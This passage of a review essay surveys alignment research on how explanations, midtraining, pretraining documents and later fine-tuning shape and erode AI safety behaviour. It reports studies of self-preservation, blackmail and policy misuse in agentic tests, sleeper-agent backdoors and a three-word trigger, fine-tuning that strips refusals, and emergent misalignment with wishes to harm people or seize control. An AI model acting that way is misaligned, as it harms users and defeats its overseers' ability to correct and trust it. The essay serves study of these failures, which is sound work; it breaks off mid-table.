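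Other kinds of later training can weaken the effect more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a small Llama model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test after training on documents, compared with 40% after question-and-answer training. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the question-and-answer data about 0.19 million. The documents avoided moral argument and associated concern for animals with good results, so the experiment tests the document format more than the teaching of reasons. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that the type of later training matters. A model that had learned compassion in midtraining scored 60.2% on a similar test. Training it to be helpful lowered this to 35.7%, while training it to write code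 made no significant difference.

*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, shows more directly how an explanation can change what a model learns from examples. The examples were chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy of a base Llama model first read documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and another read documents that attributed them to loyalty to American culture. Both copies then trained on the same chats. The first came to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

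Overlap with the chats doesn't easily explain this, since the chats were identical. The documents named the value, so the models hadn't discovered it from the cheese chats. But models trained on the documents without the cheese chats adopted the value less strongly. Similarly, Gick and Holyoak found that stating a principle helped people only when it came with two stories.

Li and colleagues then turned to agentic misalignment. They wrote a document about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It even draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on texts about this document, the models practised on simple, single-turn chats. The comparison was with the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI in which a model learns to reason about its safety policy before it answers:

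| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The deliberative-alignment models also learned from reasoning about the document, so the comparison doesn't test reasons against bare examples. The result suggests that a model benefits from learning the reasons before it sees the examples, even when the examples include reasoning. For both models, training on the documents and then on chats without reasoning still worked better than training on chats with reasoning.

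Models that read the documents first also needed fewer chats. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 matched its usual performance with about a fortieth of the chats. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many chats without reasoning, or a tenth as many with it. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring transfer this way, by how quickly someone learns the next thing. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 without the documents on enough chats with reasoning, up to 80,000, it caught up with the version that had read them. Both versions then almost never misbehaved, so the tests could no longer separate them. For a developer with plenty of good examples, the explanation might save time without changing how the model finally behaves. Harder tests could show whether that's true.

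### Explained rules and extra rules

Explaining rules might help only because it makes the document longer. Li and colleagues tested this by writing three documents around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third used the same amount of extra text to divide the rules into many subrules. The amount of training was the same for all three.

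Both longer documents reduced misbehaviour, so coverage helps. The explanations did more to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rate fell from 6% with bare rules to 2% with subrules and zero with explanations. A list of subrules leaves some cases uncovered, and a model that has learned what a rule is for may be less likely to reason that the rule doesn't apply to them. The Qwen2.5 result strongly supports this idea, but the Qwen3 result adds little because there was hardly any misuse left to prevent.

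Another comparison of this kind found almost no benefit from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on five rules through documents, example chats and RL. One version of the rules gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. For example, the third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

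None of this training reduced harmful actions in the agentic tests. Models trained on bare or assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and those trained on explained rules did so about as often. Khursheed and colleagues then used RL that rewarded breaking the rules, and the type of constitution made little difference to how readily the models learned to break them. The trained models also learned to excuse their harmful answers. After one form of this RL, 92% of those answers came with reasoning that the rules didn't cover the case, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL.

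This result counts against the simple claim that rules with reasons generalise better. But the reason used here, America's reputation for AI, was unusual. Pretraining gives a model countless examples of why people shouldn't hurt each other, but very few that mention this reputation. On Ausubel's account, a reason with so few links to what the model already knows should work poorly. The document by Li and colleagues also dealt at length with self-preservation, the main temptation in the agentic tests, while these five rules did not. Khursheed and colleagues therefore show that adding a reason isn't always enough, but not whether a better reason would have helped.

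Nor can a developer judge from the wording of a constitution which principles a model will connect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how their support for other values changed. Let $a$ be how strongly a model's choices favour some other value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the same score afterwards. The spread of the training to that value is

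$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

If training on honesty raised a model's fairness score from 0.4 to 0.7, $G$ would be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap between 0.4 and 1.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict $G$ before any training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted it, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity between a model's activations when it applied the two values in particular situations was a better predictor, at 0.45. No measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first. A version of the common-elements theory that counts shared words in the descriptions would therefore predict $G$ poorly. A version that looks for shared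 elements in the activations does moderately well, and has the advantage of making its predictions before training.

### Attempts by other laboratories

Kutasov and two other researchers worked on both of the main studies, which used similar methods and much the same family of tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models may respond differently. The most useful check comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash.

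The team trained Gemini on single-turn chats in which it gives advice on difficult problems. It then tested the model as a therapist for a client with delusions, as an agent under pressure to meet a target, in the agentic misalignment scenarios, and in five-turn conversations with an auditor that kept changing tactics. Training on the chats improved its behaviour in all four settings, though only mildly in some. Training on documents helped in most of them, often adding to the improvement from the chats. So training on advice can improve how a model acts with tools in Gemini as well as in Claude. The team also thought that critique and rewriting was the most important stage of data generation to get right, which is consistent with the 19% in the Claude experiment, but it mostly didn't test its recommendations separately.

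Gemini picked up rote habits from the same data. An early attempt to teach it when to ask for clarification taught it to ask all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible by itself, but asking was appropriate in nearly all of them, so the model learned to do it everywhere. Good explanations don't prevent this problem, which is similar to how a model trained only on refusals may refuse too much.

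Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, while pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights. For one model, about 1% of the text described AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations and why they rejected the alternative. On multiple-choice questions about such situations, this model picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model without the added text. A low score was expected there, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of those questions. But on questions for which they had generated no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. After both models had the same chat training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates on the first set of questions were 9% and 34%.

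OpenAI's experiment, which found little difference between texts about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs, used the same collection of documents on a larger model. In the chat tests, the model did at least as well after training on either kind as it did without them. Both kinds give the AI's reasons for its choice. If reasons for doing wrong improve behaviour about as much as reasons for doing right, the improvement can't come from the reasons. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, or made it quicker to recognise a test.

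That second possibility also applies to the Claude results. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models couldn't have recognised it from their pretraining data, but they could still have found it suspicious. Google DeepMind reduced this problem in its audits by checking that the conversations looked realistic.

OpenAI also tested only part of the method, because it deliberately left out safety training and followed the documents with training in maths, coding and similar reasoning. Li and colleagues had found that documents without example chats were far less effective than the two combined. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence against relying on documents alone, but weaker evidence against using them to prepare a model for safety training.

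None of these three groups trained a matching model on the same material with the reasons taken out. Their results confirm that training on advice and documents carries over to new situations at least sometimes, but they don't show how much of that is due to the reasons.

### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model could memorise its constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this by comparing many experimental versions of Claude. The versions that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and resorted to blackmail less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had to some extent internalised the content. But many of these versions differed in how much text they were trained on, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. Google DeepMind found that its early models could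 list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

After training on the constitution, Claude also gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained when they added good example chats, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to itself. This fits the earlier finding that it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name.

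In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) most clearly separate what a model recites from how it acts. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven clauses. Another copy read documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. This matches the cheese result, and comes from a separate group working at a larger scale.

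Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the clauses, and it recited and endorsed them in chat about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would not have noticed the change. In a related experiment with RL, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose profit.

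Only the 164 examples, 2% of the total, showed which motive should take priority. The other 98% fitted both motives equally well, so a sensible learner might have followed the 164 too. The result is still a warning to developers, whose training data will often contain a few bad examples.

A second experiment tested carry-over more directly. The researchers trained the model on examples that followed five of the charter's seven clauses, so the other two appeared only in the documents. The model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read the documents. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the documents described the two clauses but no longer showed anyone following them, the benefit shrank further. Much of what looks like learning from principles may therefore be learning from examples in the documents, as the common-elements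 theory would predict.

Baines and colleagues chose an invented world so that nothing from pretraining would interfere. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes most of what integrated learning is supposed to draw on. A clause about which ship should sail connects to very little in pretraining, unlike a rule against blackmail, which connects to many stories and arguments about coercion. Repeating the test with a principle that pretraining already supports, such as honesty, would reveal more. One model would read documents that explain the principle and another would read equally long documents that only state it, with the same examples in both. If the 164 contrary examples overrode the principle equally in both models, the explanation would have added nothing lasting.

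## Why does further fine-tuning remove safety training, and what resists it?

The examples that turned Baines and colleagues' shipping model away from its charter contradicted what the model had learned. But safety training can also weaken when the new data don't contradict earlier training. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers or solving maths problems. Afterwards, the model may refuse fewer harmful requests, even though nobody intended this.

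### Harmless data, fewer refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) first demonstrated that further fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The researchers trained OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama-2-7B for one pass through public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Training on the Alpaca collection raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on the Dolly collection raised the rates to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama. Both models became especially likely to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, perhaps because their safety training had covered those subjects less well.

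A company can't prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety by screening out harmful data, because harmless data can weaken it too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. People can also remove refusals on purpose by mixing some harmful examples into the training data. Lu, Sha and colleagues tested existing defences against this in *Safety Anchor* (2026), and the defences failed when the training went on long enough.

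Newer models still have the problem. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights for one pass on harmless data. They then averaged how often each model refused across seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the starting rate and the change in percentage points after each kind of training:

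| Model | Refused before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than before. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the small differences could easily be chance, but the large ones are hard to dismiss that way. Training on code barely changed how often Qwen refused, but it left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. A company therefore can't predict from the subject of its fine-tuning data how much safety its model will lose.

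One test is not enough to check a model's safety after fine-tuning. After the medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another. A general test may also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on requests designed to draw out unfair lending, the share of answers that cited sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

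### Lost safety or lost fluency?

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that benign fine-tuning can also make a model look safer. They trained four small Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets for five passes each, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average than at the start. The two models with 8 billion weights ended about where they began, and Qwen3 4B improved. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school maths.

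The choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another. The results also depended on whether the researchers counted harmful replies or failures to refuse. With more training on Alpaca, Llama 3.2 1B complied with more requests but produced less harmful content. This can happen because a model can answer a dangerous question with harmless advice.

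Some of the apparent loss of safety occurred because models stopped writing fluent replies. One dataset trained them to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. After this training, the rate of harmful replies appeared to rise to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. But the models had started to answer the safety questions with single letters too, and the classifier labelled many of these letters unsafe even though they contained no harmful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking how coherent the replies are before drawing conclusions about safety.

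Lost fluency doesn't explain every case. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a model that works with speech lost 5.3 percentage points on a reasoning test after training on harmless data, while its compliance with one set of harmful requests rose by 53.5 points. Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

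The two recent studies may disagree partly because they measured safety at different points in training. Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, which is about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues found safety at its lowest. A developer who keeps training until the model is good at its task might see a smaller loss of safety. Nobody has yet explained why safety would recover, and the recovery is hard to reconcile with any theory in which more fine-tuning just removes more of what the model learned before.

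### Interference between tasks

The simplest explanation is that a network keeps everything it has learned in the same weights, so learning a new task changes weights that an old one needs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety as the first task in a sequence and the user's own task as the next. Let $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ be the model's error on safety examples and $L_{\text{user}}(\theta)$ its error on the user's data. Starting from the safety-trained weights $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, ordinary fine-tuning looks for

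$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{user}}(\theta)$$

The user would also like $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*)\approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$, but the objective doesn't include this condition, so training will make weight changes that help with the new task even if they ruin the model's refusals.

If interference is the cause, models should best retain the task they learned last. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment consistent with this, in which models lost more safety when they learned a task after safety training than when they learned it before.

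One remedy is to mix some safety examples into the new fine-tuning data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples made a model refuse harmless requests. Mixing in safety examples seems to be better at getting a model to refuse than at teaching it when to refuse.

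Osgood's rule that new answers to old cues cause the most forgetting helps explain which data do the most damage. Many requests in general instruction data begin like harmful ones, with phrases such as "explain how to", and the example responses nearly always help. These data caused the largest loss of safety in three of Seth and colleagues' four models. Maths problems look little like harmful requests and did almost no damage. These newer results partly support the rule, but it still doesn't readily explain why dialogue summaries harmed Llama-2.

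The rule can't explain the results for code, though. All four models went through the same training procedure, but the loss ranged from 0.3 to 64.5 points, so something about how each model encoded its refusals must also have mattered. A difference between rote and integrated safety training could show up here, but Seth and colleagues didn't compare how the models had originally learned to refuse.

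Interference alone also doesn't explain why refusals suffer so much more than medical knowledge or reasoning. One reason may be that much of a chat model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its reply, where a small shift in probabilities is enough to undo it. Another may be that safety depends on a small set of directions in the weights, which broad training easily overwrites. Seth and colleagues note that researchers dispute this second explanation, because one study found that the changes behind safety can't be cleanly separated from those behind other abilities. If that finding is right, safety would be less of a separate add-on, and protecting a few directions wouldn't be enough to preserve it.

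### A pull towards the pretraining data

A model learns from vastly more text in pretraining than in safety training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the larger body of data has a stronger influence on the model, so further fine-tuning should remove safety training first. They call this elasticity, because the model seems to spring back towards its earlier state when it is fine-tuned further.

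Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small new dataset. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, so that lower is better. Their theorem then says

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll1,\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg1$$

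The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little new data should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

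The theorem is weaker than the name "elasticity" suggests. Both rates of change are positive, so the model's fit to the pretraining data also gets worse. Alignment deteriorates faster, but the theorem doesn't imply that the model returns to its state before alignment. The theorem also describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new data, and order did matter in the experiment on safety and task training. Ji and colleagues say that the main theoretical limitation is their assumption about how the data are distributed.

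The case for a return to pretraining behaviour therefore depends on their experiments. In one, they saved three versions of a model during SFT and trained each version on replies that another had written. Training a later version on an earlier one's replies gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were large (0.167 against 0.235) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also used different replies, and the earlier version's may just have been easier to predict.

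In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. They call this rebound. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Rebound doesn't necessarily mean that thorough safety training won't last, because 10,000 examples of the same kind give a model more practice but may not integrate the training any better. The speed of the loss also has a simpler explanation. SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, so a model that is very likely to refuse gets a stronger push from each harmful example. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on elasticity, likewise finds the greatest tension in examples where the model's predictions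 are far from the training targets. The stronger push would occur regardless of the pretraining data. But it doesn't explain why the models with more safe examples ended up worse, so elasticity may still be part of the answer.

The unsafe examples also pushed directly against the safety training, which harmless data don't do. Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity under benign fine-tuning by training their chat models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' choices in high-stakes situations stayed about as good or bad as they had been after chat training, rather than returning to their level at the end of pretraining. This is evidence against a general tendency for any further training to take a model back to its pretraining behaviour. It doesn't contradict the losses that Seth and colleagues found, because those were losses in refusals,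 which are a different measure.

### Suppressed but not erased

Safety training may instead leave the old behaviour intact and add something that suppresses it, in which case further training only has to disrupt the suppression. As we have seen, models often keep dangerous knowledge after unlearning, and training on harmless text can be enough to bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text, to stop a model from answering questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the safeguard quickly stopped working. The articles weren't about that kind of biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

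Animals can also keep a response that seems to have gone. Suppose a rat in one chamber learns to fear a tone that comes before a shock. It then hears the tone many times without a shock in a second chamber, and the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. The fear comes back when the rat returns to the first chamber, and it can come back even in a third chamber that wasn't used in the training. The psychologist Mark Bouton showed that extinction doesn't erase the original learning. He concluded that it teaches the animal something new about the tone, and that this later learning depends more on the surroundings than the original fear does.

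The comparison with language models is only an analogy, in which a model learns in pretraining to continue a harmful text, then learns in safety training to refuse, and the refusal is the part that depends on the context. The analogy fits the way safety training often fails when a model moves from chat to using tools, since the weights stay the same and only the situation changes. It fits fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuning changes the weights and could erase a refusal altogether, whereas moving a rat to another chamber doesn't change what the rat remembers.

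An older idea offers a way to find out whether it does. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later learned the same lists again. He measured what had remained by the time he saved:

$$\text{savings}=\frac{T_1-T_2}{T_1}$$

Here $T_1$ is the time he first needed to learn the list and $T_2$ is the time he needed to relearn it. He still saved about a third of the time after a day and about a fifth after a month. Savings can reveal a memory that someone can no longer recall.

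Researchers could apply the same measure to a model that has lost its refusals, by counting how many safety examples it needs to become as safe as it was and comparing that with the number it needed the first time. If it needed far fewer, that would mean fine-tuning had mostly hidden the refusals, and if it needed about as many, that would mean fine-tuning had erased them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal assessment of harm. This suggests that the model would need far fewer examples, because it would only have to relearn how to respond to harm it still recognises.

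A quick repair isn't necessarily evidence of savings, though. Seth and colleagues raised their clinical assistant's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% in about four seconds without retraining, but they did it by blending in weights from models that still had their safety training. The repair therefore doesn't show how much safety the assistant itself had kept.

### Does earlier training last longer?

If safety training is fragile because it comes late, developers could try teaching safety earlier. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining, and much of the effect lasted through later training on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

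It's less clear that the documents' effect lasted because the model was trained on them early. Tice and colleagues also tested a version that added them only in the final 1% of the base model's training, using about a tenth as much text. After chat training, this model picked the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the one trained on the documents throughout. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require early exposure or the full amount of text.

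The test with 728 million tokens of harmless training doesn't show that early alignment is harder to remove either. Models that had never read the special documents also kept their alignment levels, so there was no loss for the documents to prevent. The harmless training also included multiple-choice questions, the same format as the alignment test, which may have helped all the models keep their levels. To show that early alignment training protects a model, researchers would need to use fine-tuning that reduces alignment in models without that early training.

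Tice and colleagues did test fine-tuning that strong in one experiment, training their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. This caused emergent misalignment in every model, and no version of pretraining consistently reduced the effect. One of the models had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

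A model can keep its good behaviour through billions of tokens of ordinary training and still lose it after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Harmful examples all push in much the same direction, whereas ordinary data may disturb safe behaviour but don't consistently push against it. Some later training may even help preserve earlier training, as RL that rewarded harmlessness may have done for Claude's constitution training. A claim that safety training is durable is therefore informative only if it specifies the later training that the safe behaviour survived.

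### Knowledge a model never had

O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance when they removed information from the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed the 8% to 9% of documents that mentioned several terms linked to dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. The models still resisted this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either.

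This is the strongest durability in any of these experiments, but it came from the models not knowing the answers to questions about dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may be as little use to an attacker as one that refuses to share it, but it hasn't learned any safe behaviour.

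Ebbinghaus's measure would distinguish a model that never learned a subject from one that knows it but declines to discuss it. The first would show no savings, so an attacker would need good material to teach it the subject from the beginning, while the second would only have to change its response. Even a well-integrated value might therefore look fragile compared with ignorance, because the model still has the knowledge it declines to share. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents full of false biology, to go further than leaving them ignorant. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the questions it was supposed to make harder.

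Filtering works less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose developers had filtered out more general harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because those come from a small number of documents, whereas a model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude or to try to help with a crime. It may even need some knowledge of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

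Experiments by Tice and colleagues support that last suggestion. Removing most discussion of AI from pretraining lowered their model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, a much smaller improvement than they got by adding examples of good conduct. Those examples often show an AI considering a harmful option and then rejecting it, while a model trained only on filtered text has seen few examples of either step.

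### Bad behaviour that outlasts safety training

Unwanted behaviour can be durable too. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then misbehave. The hidden behaviour could survive SFT, RL and even adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to resist them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

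A hidden behaviour could survive safety training without being deeply integrated. If the training rarely or never includes the trigger, the model doesn't learn a new response to it. Similarly, people in Bugelski's experiment kept their memory of an old list when the new list used different cues.

A small experiment in the 2023 study of benign fine-tuning shows how arbitrary such a cue can be. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary refusals and 100 harmful examples that all ended with the same three meaningless words. The model then gave harmful replies to only 4.2% of plain harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the three words followed the request. The model learned this response by rote, and its narrowness keeps later training from affecting it. We therefore can't assume that lasting learning is well integrated.

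Bad tendencies without a trigger seem easier to correct. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, which raised its rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. After chat training, it behaved better than a model trained without them. Perhaps the documents made bad conduct easier to identify and correct in later training. But when the researchers added such documents only towards the end of the base model's training, the harm could last.

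Developers can also make good behaviour last without making the model understand it any better. Lu and colleagues chose eight harmful requests and recorded the model's final activations on each, just before it would begin to refuse. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which one example in ten was harmful, penalising any change in those activations. On average, 5.7% of its replies to harmful requests were harmful afterwards, compared with 70.7% without the penalty, and it learned its new tasks just as well. Like Qi and colleagues' method of holding the first few tokens steady, this protects refusals by limiting what fine-tuning can change. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply such a penalty to every customer's training, but someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

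## Would a single learned character explain the results better?

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it recommended absolute censorship. Rote learning doesn't explain this, because the advice and the question had no wording in common. Integrated learning doesn't easily explain it either, because no principle of investing leads to censorship. But the same sort of person might well recommend both risky investments and censorship. On a rival view based on this observation, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training mostly selects among them. Behaviours that have nothing else in common would then change together because they belong to one character.

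### Training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim to have originated it. To predict the next line of a story, a base model has to represent what the characters want and believe. It therefore learns to write as real people, fictional villains and robots from films, which the paper calls personas. Chat training refines one persona, the Assistant, and the model writes that persona's lines when it replies to a user.

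In the version of *the persona selection model* posted on a forum, they describe each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Written as Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is character $c$, after an example in which it gives reply $y$ to request $x$, is

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Training a model on a reply makes the characters who would have given that reply more likely, so the model also picks up their other habits. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. One answer put the number of US states at 38.

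The distinction between rote and integrated learning concerns how broadly a model applies what it learns, but the persona selection model also predicts what it will learn. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it to say either that it doesn't know the prompt or that it can't share it. Both replies protect the prompt equally well, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first reply will make the model more willing to lie about other things. The rote–integrated distinction gives no reason to expect this difference.

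If the Assistant is a learned character, facts about it should also affect the model's behaviour, even without examples of that behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to reply as Pangolin, the model replied in German. Claude behaved worse when a test scenario gave the AI another name, perhaps because Anthropic had trained good behaviour into a character called Claude.

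### A narrow lesson that spreads and one that doesn't

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published a further account in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with code that had a security flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, its replies then included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious. A well-meaning assistant leaves a serious flaw in 2% of its programs by accident, while a malicious one does so deliberately in 60%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 30, so the probability rises to about 3% after one example, 47% after two and 96% after three. Since malicious characters also tend to want other bad things, the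 model would then expect the Assistant to behave badly outside programming too.

Now suppose the user asks for a program with a security flaw. Both characters would write it equally often, say 90% of the time, so after 6,000 examples the probability of malice is still 1 in 1,000. Marks and colleagues report a similar result in real training. When researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code but kept the same programs as replies, the model learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

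The common-elements theory does not easily explain this pair of results, because the replies were the same in both cases and neither set of prompts resembles a question about ruling the world. It could explain them only if the writer's intention counted as an element.

But this calculation is far too simple. It implies that 6,000 flawed programs would leave no doubt about the Assistant's character, yet models trained on them still give many acceptable answers. Marks and colleagues also think that treating fine-tuning purely as an update on evidence goes somewhat too far.

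Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o scored 30 replies to each of eight open-ended questions, where 100 means fully aligned:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
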